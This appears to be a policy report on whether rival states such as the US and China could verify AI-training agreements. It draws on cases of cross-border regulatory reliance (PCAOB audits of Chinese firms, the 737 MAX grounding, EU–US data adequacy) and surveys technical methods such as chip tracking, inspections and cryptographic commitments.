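A company that sells shares to the public hires an outside auditor to check its accounts. After auditors missed frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. Its inspectors choose some of an audit firm's past audits and read the working papers, which record the evidence the auditor gathered. They also inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

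The board's rules let it rely partly on a foreign regulator's inspections. To decide how much, it considers the foreign system's quality, openness, funding, past performance and independence from the auditing profession. The board therefore weighs both formal independence and past performance, although the rule covers independence from accountants rather than from the government.

By 2022, more than 50 jurisdictions were meeting the PCAOB's inspection requirements and only China and Hong Kong were not, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes China as an outlier since 2002 and mentions 2009 rules in which China's securities regulator limited what American regulators could do. China argued that foreign inspections infringed its sovereignty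 and that working papers might contain state secrets.

The European Union, however, was willing to rely on Chinese oversight. In 2011 the European Commission recognised China's supervision of auditors as equivalent to the EU's own, which allowed member states to leave inspections to Chinese regulators if China relied on their regulators in return. Europe risked less by doing so, because far fewer large Chinese companies had listed their shares there than in New York.

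In 2020 the United States stopped tolerating foreign limits on its audit inspections. That April, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) of sales. In December President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the SEC to identify listed companies whose auditors the PCAOB cannot inspect completely because of a foreign authority's position. If a company was identified three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in its shares. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

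The only test under the Act is whether American inspectors can get access, so a Chinese inspectorate with a perfect record and complete protection from dismissal would not have satisfied it. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Congress wanted direct access, but it cannot show how American officials would have weighed a strong Chinese record if the law had let them.

More than 200 companies based in China faced removal from American exchanges, according to CFO Dive. On 26 August 2022, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and China signed an agreement on access. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) calls it the most detailed and prescriptive agreement the board had ever reached with China. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could read complete, unredacted working papers and interview anyone who had worked on an audit.

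China's securities regulator described the same agreement a little differently, saying that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. The domestic regulator thus kept a role in mediating the foreign inspectors' access, but did not replace them.

On the day the agreement was signed, the board's chair, Erica Williams, said that inspectors still had to test it before the board decided in December whether China was complying (PCAOB, 2022). More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and the board then concluded that it had complete access.

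PCAOB inspectors examined four audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PwC Hong Kong. Some were audits of large state-owned companies or companies in sensitive industries, which Chinese authorities had previously put off limits. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG's audits and three of PwC's. In each of those seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work, though the company's accounts might still have been accurate.

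Across all the firms the board inspected that year, about 40% of audits had deficiencies this serious. If each of the eight Chinese audits had independently carried the same 40% risk, the chance of finding at least seven deficient audits would have been below 1%. But inspectors choose audits that look risky, and four audits from one firm tend to share weaknesses, so these eight are weak evidence about Chinese auditing as a whole. Williams also told reporters that such rates were "not unexpected" in places the board was inspecting for the first time, according to CNN (2023).

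The findings still suggest that the United States was right to want to inspect the firms itself. China's finance ministry and Hong Kong's audit regulator had supervised them for years, yet US inspectors found serious problems within weeks. Chinese regulators can be severe when they choose. In 2024 they fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months over its audits of Evergrande, a failed property developer. But they acted after Evergrande had collapsed, so the penalty shows that they are willing to punish a known failure and is weaker evidence that they can find a hidden one.

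Direct access settled the dispute, and China granted it in response to a threat. According to Rappler (2023), the inspections followed more than a decade of negotiations. China agreed less than two years after Congress set a penalty for refusing. A state that wanted inspectors in a rival's data centres would need to make a comparable threat, such as withholding advanced chips or access to its market.

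China could also reduce what the inspectors would see in future by taking companies off American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-controlled companies, including the oil groups PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The first inspections still covered some state-owned companies, but once a company stops selling shares in America, the PCAOB eventually loses the ability to inspect its audits. A government could likewise move its most sensitive AI work to sites outside an agreement. A rival might not notice a training run moving to a military site, because the move would not be public as the delistings were.

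### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The regulator in an aircraft manufacturer's country examines the design and issues a type certificate. Regulators in other countries usually validate that certificate instead of testing the aircraft from scratch, concentrating on features that are new or unusual and on any extra requirements of their own. Agreements between governments set out how much of each other's work the regulators will accept, and the United States and China expanded theirs in 2017.

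Relying on a foreign regulator saves much duplicated work, and it usually rests on shared interests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shares China's interest in safe Boeing jets, since the same models fly in America. China therefore usually followed the FAA, which knew Boeing's aircraft best, according to the Oman Observer's *China’s 737 move shows growing global aviation clout*.

The weak point in the 737 MAX case was the relationship between the FAA and Boeing. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. A single faulty sensor could trigger the software repeatedly.

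In October 2018, a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software caused a Lion Air flight to crash off Indonesia, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The estimate became public only at a congressional hearing in December 2019, too late for any foreign regulator to act on it.

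On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China was the first country to ground the model, doing so within 20 hours according to Zhou and Lu in the South China Morning Post. The Civil Aviation Administration of China said that this crash and an earlier one had both involved new aircraft during take-off and were similar to some degree. Its order grounded 96 jets, according to the Oman Observer's *China orders airlines to suspend use of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft*.

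The FAA reaffirmed that the aircraft was safe and, according to Fortune (2019), still held this position after the EU banned the plane. By 13 March, regulators in India, Singapore, Turkey, South Korea, Canada, Australia and elsewhere had also broken with the FAA, according to Business Travel News' *Feng Zhenglin*, a profile of the head of the Chinese regulator. The FAA grounded the plane later that day, citing satellite tracking data and new evidence from the wreckage.

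Formal independence cannot explain which regulator these governments followed, because the Chinese regulator reports to the Ministry of Transport, according to Goh's explainer for Reuters, and the FAA is part of the US Transportation Department. The other governments also did not need to trust China's judgement, because they could see for themselves that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months. China's decision mostly made it easier for them to act before the FAA did.

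China may also have had other motives, since it was negotiating with Washington over trade at the time. The *Oman Observer*'s article on China's aviation clout suggests that the grounding may have given it extra leverage. But the order was expensive for Chinese airlines, and aviation analysts told the newspaper that China had to ground the planes regardless of its relations with the United States. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*, an article from The Washington Post, treated the grounding as a sign that the FAA was no longer the world's only authority on aircraft safety.

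The FAA then let the regulators who had stopped relying on it review its work. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, examined how the FAA had certified the flight controls. The panel reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. The FAA's assurances to foreign governments had rested partly on false information from Boeing.

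Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors, and pilots had to train for the failure in a simulator. The three regulators then took different lengths of time to let the aircraft fly again.

| Regulator | Grounded the aircraft | Cleared it | What it did before clearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Required approved design changes, new pilot training and clear findings about the crashes, and ran its own test flights |
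| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | Reviewed the flight controls beyond MCAS and ran its own test flights |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | Reviewed the new software and ran test flights, including one with its administrator at the controls |

Foreign regulators had deferred to the FAA because of its long record, but it lost much of that deference within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. Other regulators restored their approval of the aircraft after reviewing the evidence themselves. They still kept the old system, in which the FAA did most of the certification work on the redesign and European regulators chose which parts to re-examine. The case roughly fits the view that a domestic regulator's findings are credible once someone else has checked them.

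China's delay is harder to interpret. Its regulator cleared the aircraft more than a year after the FAA, and no Chinese airline carried passengers on one again until January 2023. The pandemic had reduced demand for flights, and relations with Washington were poor. A rival can also use technical caution as a bargaining tool, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the delay reflected safety concerns.

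### What European judges mean by independence

EU law restricts the export of personal data, because companies could otherwise escape European privacy rules by moving the data abroad. The simplest way to lift the restriction is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects data adequately. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "adequate" to mean "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own protection. The Commission must also consider whether the country has an independent supervisory authority.

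Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) treats the obstacles democracies place on transfers of personal data to one another as a measure of how far they trust each other's commitment to rights and the rule of law. This measure is unusual because judges can overrule politicians who want to express trust. The EU's Court of Justice has twice annulled adequacy decisions about the United States, in cases brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems.

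The Court had already defined independence strictly in cases about the EU's own members. In 2010 it held that German states could not lawfully supervise the authorities that enforced privacy law against companies. The risk of political influence was enough, without proof that any minister had interfered, partly because officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please their supervisors. In 2014 the Court ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early, even though Hungary had replaced the whole office. It thought that a government able to cut terms short could make a commissioner compliant.

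The Court applied similar reasoning to American surveillance in 2020, in *Schrems II*. The United States had offered Europeans an ombudsperson to look into complaints about its intelligence agencies. The Court objected that the secretary of state appointed this official, that she belonged to the State Department and that she had no specific protection from dismissal. She also could not give the agencies binding orders. The Court found these rules inadequate without examining how well she had handled complaints.

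### A review court inside the Justice Department

The United States tried to meet these objections in October 2022. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 limited how American agencies could collect foreigners' communications, and a regulation by the attorney general created the Data Protection Review Court, as eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* explains. Despite its name, the court is part of the Justice Department.

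A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a data protection authority at home, which passes the complaint to the US government. An official under the director of national intelligence investigates first. The complainant can then ask three judges from the review court to review the case, with a special advocate to argue her side. The attorney general appoints the judges but can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Their decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

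At the end, the complainant receives only a standard statement that the review either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy. Since she would get the same statement either way, it should not change her view of whether anyone spied on her unlawfully. The secrecy is understandable, because a more informative answer would help foreign spies learn whether American agencies were watching them. But it means Europeans can judge the institution only by its design.

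The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was supposed to oversee that institution. Its five members come from both parties, serve six-year terms and review American counterterrorism programmes. Biden's order asked the board to review the complaints system every year, and its staff have security clearances that let them see far more than any European official can.

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, board members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten received emails asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and the administration dismissed them, along with the board's Democratic chair. This left the board with one Republican and too few members to take formal decisions, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy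 and Civil Liberties* (2025).

A judge ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered reinstatement. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The statute gave members fixed terms but did not specify when the president could dismiss them, and the appeals judges thought a restriction on dismissal had to be explicit unless the body decided cases like a court. Foreign readers of the statute could have mistaken a fixed term for protection from dismissal. The judges later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided the Slaughter case.

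These events did not affect the next European judgment. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the 2023 adequacy decision that accepted the American changes. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules on the review court's appointments and operation adequately protected the judges' independence, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*. It added that the Commission could amend or repeal its decision if American law became weaker.

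The General Court judged the facts as they stood when the Commission adopted the decision in July 2023, so it did not consider the dismissals of January 2025. It also had no record of the review court's work to assess, because the Justice Department did not announce that court's first judges until November 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) argued that earlier case law required judges to consider later developments too. A rival state that assessed a regulator this way would still be relying on the regulator's rules after learning that the government had removed some of the people who oversaw them.

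Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice (Case C-703/25 P; EUR-Lex, 2025). In May 2026, Scott did not expect the judges to hear arguments before the end of the year (*The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, 2026).

### Reliance after the loss of independence

The review court deals with government spying, but the EU relies mainly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to oversee the conduct of companies that receive European data. Schrems's organisation, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). The decision mentions that the president could dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which stopped being true when the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in June 2026.

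In this case, a foreign power had written down its reasons for relying on a regulator, and one of those reasons disappeared on a known date. The European Commission at first said only that it had "taken note" of the US Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter and would analyse it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026). On 31 July, Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, asked the Commission on behalf of the EU's national data protection authorities to assess closely whether the arrangement still worked.

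By 19 November the Commission had neither suspended the adequacy decision nor published a formal conclusion. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) describes a conference at which Louisa Klingvall of the Commission spoke of an "ongoing assessment" but was mostly confident that the ruling would not endanger the arrangement. Alex Greenstein, who runs the American side of the arrangement, said that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and that its existing orders remained in force. Schrems's lawyers were preparing a new challenge.

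Greenstein bases his argument on what the FTC does, while Schrems bases his on what the president could make it do. European case law supports Schrems's argument, since the Court of Justice has treated the risk of political influence alone as enough to compromise a regulator's independence. Continued enforcement may reassure an official who expects the FTC to keep acting as it has. It is less reassuring about cases in which the president has a strong interest, because the FTC may not have faced one since the ruling.

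The Commission also has a reason to sound confident. More than 3,700 organisations use the arrangement, and stopping it would disrupt business on both sides of the Atlantic. The model of a rival's decision described earlier assumed that a state neither gained nor lost by leaving an agreement. Suppose instead that relying on a regulator brings a gain of 1 if the other side complies and a loss of 9 if it cheats, and that leaving costs 5. If p is the chance of compliance, staying is better when

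p − 9(1 − p) > −5,

which means whenever p is above 40%. If leaving cost nothing, the threshold would be 90%.

A government may keep relying on a foreign regulator that it only half trusts. The Commission's conduct is consistent with real confidence in the FTC, but also with serious doubts that officials feared the consequences of acting on. A rival that could leave an AI agreement with little loss, perhaps because it already had large training runs planned, would need much more persuading to rely on another state's regulator.

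An executive order may partly replace the missing FTC protection. The August Verfassungsblog article suggests that the president could bind himself by such an order not to interfere with the FTC's work on European data, though it expresses doubt that he will. He would then have to repeal the order publicly before he could lawfully interfere. This would have some value for a rival because the repeal would serve as a warning, but the members dismissed from the privacy board maintain that Trump had already violated the existing order without repealing it.

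Formal independence decided *Schrems II* and *Latombe*, with opposite results. Both judgments relied little on track record or direct access, and no European inspector visited an American intelligence agency. This reliance on written rules suits a court, which has to give reasons that apply to every country. Intelligence services in a rival state do not have to reason this way, and would probably give the January dismissals more weight than the General Court did.

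### Failures that reach the public

A plane crash cannot stay secret, and fraud often comes to light when a company runs out of money. Foreign governments could therefore check the FAA's assurances against crashes, and American investors could check audits against bankruptcies. Unlawful surveillance, however, may never come to light. Schrems brought his first case after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked the agency's secrets in 2013. Without that leak, the Court of Justice might have had little to examine.

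A secret training run is more like surveillance than a faulty aircraft, because it may cause no visible failure. A regulator can then build a long record of clean reports without facing a public test like the one the FAA failed. Its record would be more informative if outsiders sometimes learned the truth from another source, such as a whistleblower or a satellite image, and could check whether the regulator had already reported it.

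Governments can also reverse a mistake more easily in commerce. China grounded its aircraft in a day, and the Commission can suspend data transfers. A rival that discovers a hidden training run can leave the agreement just as quickly, but the other side would keep any model it had already trained. The rival would therefore want to detect the run before it finished, and none of these three arrangements had to detect breaches that fast.

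The officials who negotiate with the other side may not make the final decision. Congress forced the confrontation over Chinese audits after regulators had negotiated for years, and European judges twice annulled decisions that the Commission had defended. An American president might accept a Chinese regulator's report on AI, and Congress might then vote to demand inspectors. China's leaders face no such vote, though their security services might object in private.

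## What outside and technical verification can establish alone

Congress insisted on sending its own inspectors to read Chinese audit files, and most researchers who study AI verification would want something similar. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have all introduced some form of official audit for AI, with developers reporting on their own systems, but says self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous AI development, and make verification a key part of the plan because the two countries do not trust each other.

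A sceptic could go further and say that only outside or technical evidence should count. To test this claim, suppose a state with no domestic regulator has promised to declare its large training runs. Its rival must then use satellites, inspectors and machines to work out whether the state is keeping its promise.

### What a rival can see from outside

National technical means can show general features of a state's AI industry, such as how much it spends on chips and power stations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues value these methods mainly because they make it harder for a state to leave a site off its declaration. They don't expect such methods to reveal what the chips are computing. Even a successful cyber attack is unlikely to give a rival continuous access to every computation in another state's data centres.

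Small sites are also hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders can detect a data centre with computing power equivalent to 10,000 H100s, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. The figure comes from a single analysis of open sources. It shows that detection is possible at this size, but nobody has established the smallest size that outsiders can detect, and the paper acknowledges that it did not look closely at deliberate concealment.

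The size matters because it determines how long a large training run would take. In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a site with 5,000 of them, half the size of the one in the analysis, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. EU law requires the developer of a run that large to notify the European Commission. If the promise covered only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, breaking it at the same site would take about 16 years. Sixteen such sites could complete the run in a year if splitting it between them lost no efficiency.

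Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a rival that knew how many a factory had shipped could look for the ones that were missing. The United States could do this more easily for chips that Nvidia exports than for chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

### What inspectors add

Outside inspection can begin as soon as a state agrees to it. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. This is largely why they think states could verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

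Outside verification works better for locating chips than for finding out what they are doing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The inspector therefore could not tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

Inspectors could avoid this problem by checking what the chips can do. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, but far less when a finished model answers written questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Each group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment and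 keep monitoring it, but they would not have to read any code. The method probably needs only minor changes to existing technology.

It suits a ban on large training runs better than a promise to declare them, because a state allowed to train large models will want some data centres with fast connections throughout. The rival still needs evidence of what the chips in those data centres computed.

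### What hardware can record

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which are in wide commercial use, can already produce evidence of this kind. They have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while the chip works on it and lets the chip issue a signed statement of which software it is running.

The chip can also help show where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that times how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The method reveals only a rough location and nothing about the work being done, which makes it less intrusive than an inspection. But Scher and Thiergart point out that it depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the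 location.

All such evidence requires the rival to trust the chip. Chinese officials would have to believe that Nvidia had not hidden a second function in its chips, and American officials would have to believe the same of Huawei. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, and that techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. If states agreed on a new chip with better features, it would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the chips in use.

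Separate monitoring devices avoid part of this problem because they can use older, simpler components, which both states could make together or test. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept data sent between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared work, and sensors that measure things like power use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reliably distinguish training from other work when a government is trying to disguise the training.

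Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think some separate devices might take as little as several months of focused work.

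A rival can also have parts of a declared training run repeated. The state that declared the run keeps records of it at many stages, and a data centre that both states oversee repeats a sample of the steps. If the results match, the declared run probably produced the declared model. The states can then add up the time all the chips spent on confirmed work and see how much chip time is unaccounted for.

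Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the rival confirms 6.9 million of them. The missing 0.3 million could supply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, far less than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs. Over a year, the same gap would add up to about half such a run. If ten data centres each had that gap, the unexplained computation would be enough for about five runs a year. The rival therefore needs to know about all the data centres, because a 4% gap that is harmless in one could be serious across a country.

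Repeating the work also requires a data centre that both states trust with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

### Proving what a computer did without revealing it

Harack and colleagues designed a scheme that would let a state prove claims about its computations while keeping the computations secret. It relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix the contents of a file without revealing them. A common method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can in practice find another file that produces the original string.

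The method normally mixes a secret random number into the file first. Otherwise, if the file contained only a site's chip count, the rival could try every plausible count until one produced the same string.

For a promise about training runs, the scheme would work like this:

1. Engineers from both states inspect the hardware in the data centre and then monitor it, to make sure that nobody changes it or adds another connection.
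2. The state runs its computations as usual. The hardware automatically produces commitments to the data involved, including the code and the model, and the rival receives the strings.
3. Later, the state sends the original data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre. The two states have built this centre together and guard it together, and neither can read what is inside.
4. The rival sends its tests to the same place, also encrypted.
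5. The neutral centre calculates the commitments again from the data it has received. If they match the strings that the rival already holds, the state has supplied the true data.
6. The centre runs the tests, and both states see the results.

| Information | What the inspected state learns | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and code | It already has them | Only what the test results imply |
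| Commitments | It can calculate them itself | Strings that it cannot read |
| Secret parts of the tests | Nothing | It wrote them |
| Whether the data match and the tests pass | The answer | The same answer |

Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that the rival's tests need protection too. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A state that knew the questions in advance could also train its model to pass the test without making it safer. Checking the size of a training run would raise fewer difficulties, since the test would mostly count operations and both states could read it.

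A dishonest rival might write a test whose answer would reveal a secret. Limiting answers to pass or fail would help, because each could then reveal at most one bit of information. A few hundred such answers could not contain a copy of a modern model, but they could still reveal some valuable facts about it.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways of producing the commitments. One uses the confidential computing features in AI chips, and the other uses new devices in the data centre's network that commit to all the traffic passing through them. A state could run both at once, so that a hidden flaw in the chips would not also defeat the network devices.

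A small version of this exchange has already worked. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks that companies and government institutes could use the approach at scale now for commercial models. He doubts that it could protect state secrets, because the makers of confidential computing did not design it to resist a determined attack by the United States or China. Because the partners were willing, the demonstration is better evidence that the method protects secrets than that it would detect cheating.

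Cryptographic verification has some appeal in China. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its data. This is true of computations that the hardware recorded. The scheme provides no evidence about a data centre that neither state has equipped with such hardware, and satellites or spies would still have to find it.

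### How soon the methods could be ready

Baker and colleagues group the available verification methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle check all four points at which a state might cheat, from a false description of a declared run to a hidden data centre. The layers cover only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
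|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The closest view of what the chips do | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Sensors, with repeated computations | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Probably needs separate, jointly trusted computers |
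| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, and arms control has used them | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Hard for anyone else to check |

The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the chip features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. They base this on published research and 18 expert interviews, in a working paper released before formal peer review.

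How much assurance the layers provide together depends heavily on whether they are largely independent, as claimed. Suppose three of them each miss a violation one time in three and never raise a false alarm. If they fail independently, three clean results are 27 times as likely when the state complies as when it cheats. A rival that began 80% sure of compliance would then be 99% sure. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a cheating state has found one weakness that defeats all three, such as a flaw in the computers that analyse their data. Three clean results are then only 7.5 times as likely when the state complies, and the rival ends up 97% sure. That may be too little for a rival that would suffer a lasting military disadvantage if it were wrong.

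Harack and colleagues also assess whether states could verify whole agreements. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They say "maybe" for a joint system to detect AI emergencies. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years. These estimates allow for several difficulties, including governments spreading AI training over many small sites, but assume that governments want the system to work.

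Interest has grown since then. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Shih and colleagues, who come from China, the United States and elsewhere, begin their November paper by turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They then discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods above, inspectors presumably belong to oversight, commitments to proof, and monitoring devices to infrastructure, and a single scheme might use all of them. The paper treats the three approaches as complementary, so it gives little support to the idea that technical proof makes human checks unnecessary.

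### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

A state may refuse a verification method, even one that works perfectly, because of what else it would reveal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem is central to why arms control agreements are scarce. A rival needs to see enough of a state's forces to know that it is complying, but the same access may show the rival where to attack. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely show, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer fewer weapons.

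In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections set up in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to listen to Iraqi officials' communications. A government that remembers this has a reason to fear inspectors even when it has no forbidden weapons.

How hard it is to verify compliance depends partly on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large and fixed, and satellites can recognise them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. A large data centre is also easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. An inspector measuring one training run could learn how quickly the state could assemble computing power in a crisis.

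Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment to reduce the danger. They also suggest studying data centres in containers, which inspectors would check before an army moved them to a secret place.

Daley adds that better monitoring technology can make the trade-off worse. Better analysis helps a rival detect cheating with less access, but also helps the rival extract secrets from harmless-looking records. The pattern of a laboratory's reports might reveal how often it runs experiments, and a list of broken chips might show how reliable the country's computers are. The rival can also store the records and analyse them again in ten years with much better AI.

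A hypothetical example shows how this could prevent a deal. Suppose a rival needs its inspectors to spend at least 60 days a year in the other state's data centres, and that state will accept up to 80. They can settle on 70. New software then lets the inspectors do the same job in 40 days, but it also lets them infer so much else that the state will now accept only 30. The improvement in the rival's technology has made an agreement impossible.

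But if the state would still accept 80 days, the new software would have made agreement easier. Daley offers an argument and some history to support the claim that better monitoring can narrow the space for agreement, but no measurements to show that it usually will.

The obvious reply is the commitment scheme, which Harack and colleagues say would in theory remove the trade-off if it were perfect. Daley accepts that cryptography can limit what each message reveals. But the timing and number of messages may still be informative, and the rival can combine them with satellite images and job advertisements. A state could hide its timing by sending one commitment a day regardless of its activity, but a new power station would be harder to hide.

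Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on an inspector's promise to ignore what she saw. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks. It is not yet known whether anyone could do so for a whole agreement, against a government's spies.

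Domestic politics can also raise the amount of access a rival demands. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification for the point that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents can treat every imaginable method of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

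Daley proposes that experts from both states test such claims before negotiating positions harden, and that they keep some of the details secret. One reason for secrecy, given in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is that research on verification could show evaders how to avoid detection.

A domestic regulator has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can enter the most secret hall in a data centre without revealing anything to the rival, so its government has less to fear from the visit. For the same reason, the rival has little evidence of what the regulator saw.

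### What these methods need from domestic bodies

The sceptic is right to the extent that the rival in this test has not had to believe a domestic regulator. But nearly every method other than spying requires the state being checked to make companies on its territory cooperate. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that laws, commercial interests and sovereignty may limit verification before technology does. It also leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

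Tracking chips requires an initial inventory. Millions of chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart propose that owners report their chips and inspectors then verify the reports. After that, someone has to record every sale, move and failure. If inspectors count 9,950 chips where 10,000 are listed, a good register could show that the missing 50 burned out in March and where the remains are.

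Inspectors also need a list of sites, just as nuclear inspectors need a state's accounts of its nuclear material. A domestic body can compile one from planning permits, electricity contracts and company accounts that foreigners have no right to see. The rival can check the list against its own satellite images, so it does not have to take the list on trust. A large data centre missing from the list would be evidence of cheating.

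A private company can turn away foreign inspectors unless its own country's law requires it to admit them. That law would also have to require the company to install monitoring devices and keep records. China has some of the necessary rules. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public. But no rule gives independent evaluators ongoing access to a laboratory while it trains a model. A newer Chinese framework recommends that developers check safety during training but does not require it.

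An ordinary government department could do all this work, because the regulator does not need to be independent if outsiders can check the inventory, the site list and the devices themselves. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on a discussion forum, calls true regulatory independence unrealistic in China but competence and transparency plausible goals. It cites the IAEA inspectors who already work there alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies within Party-led ministries.

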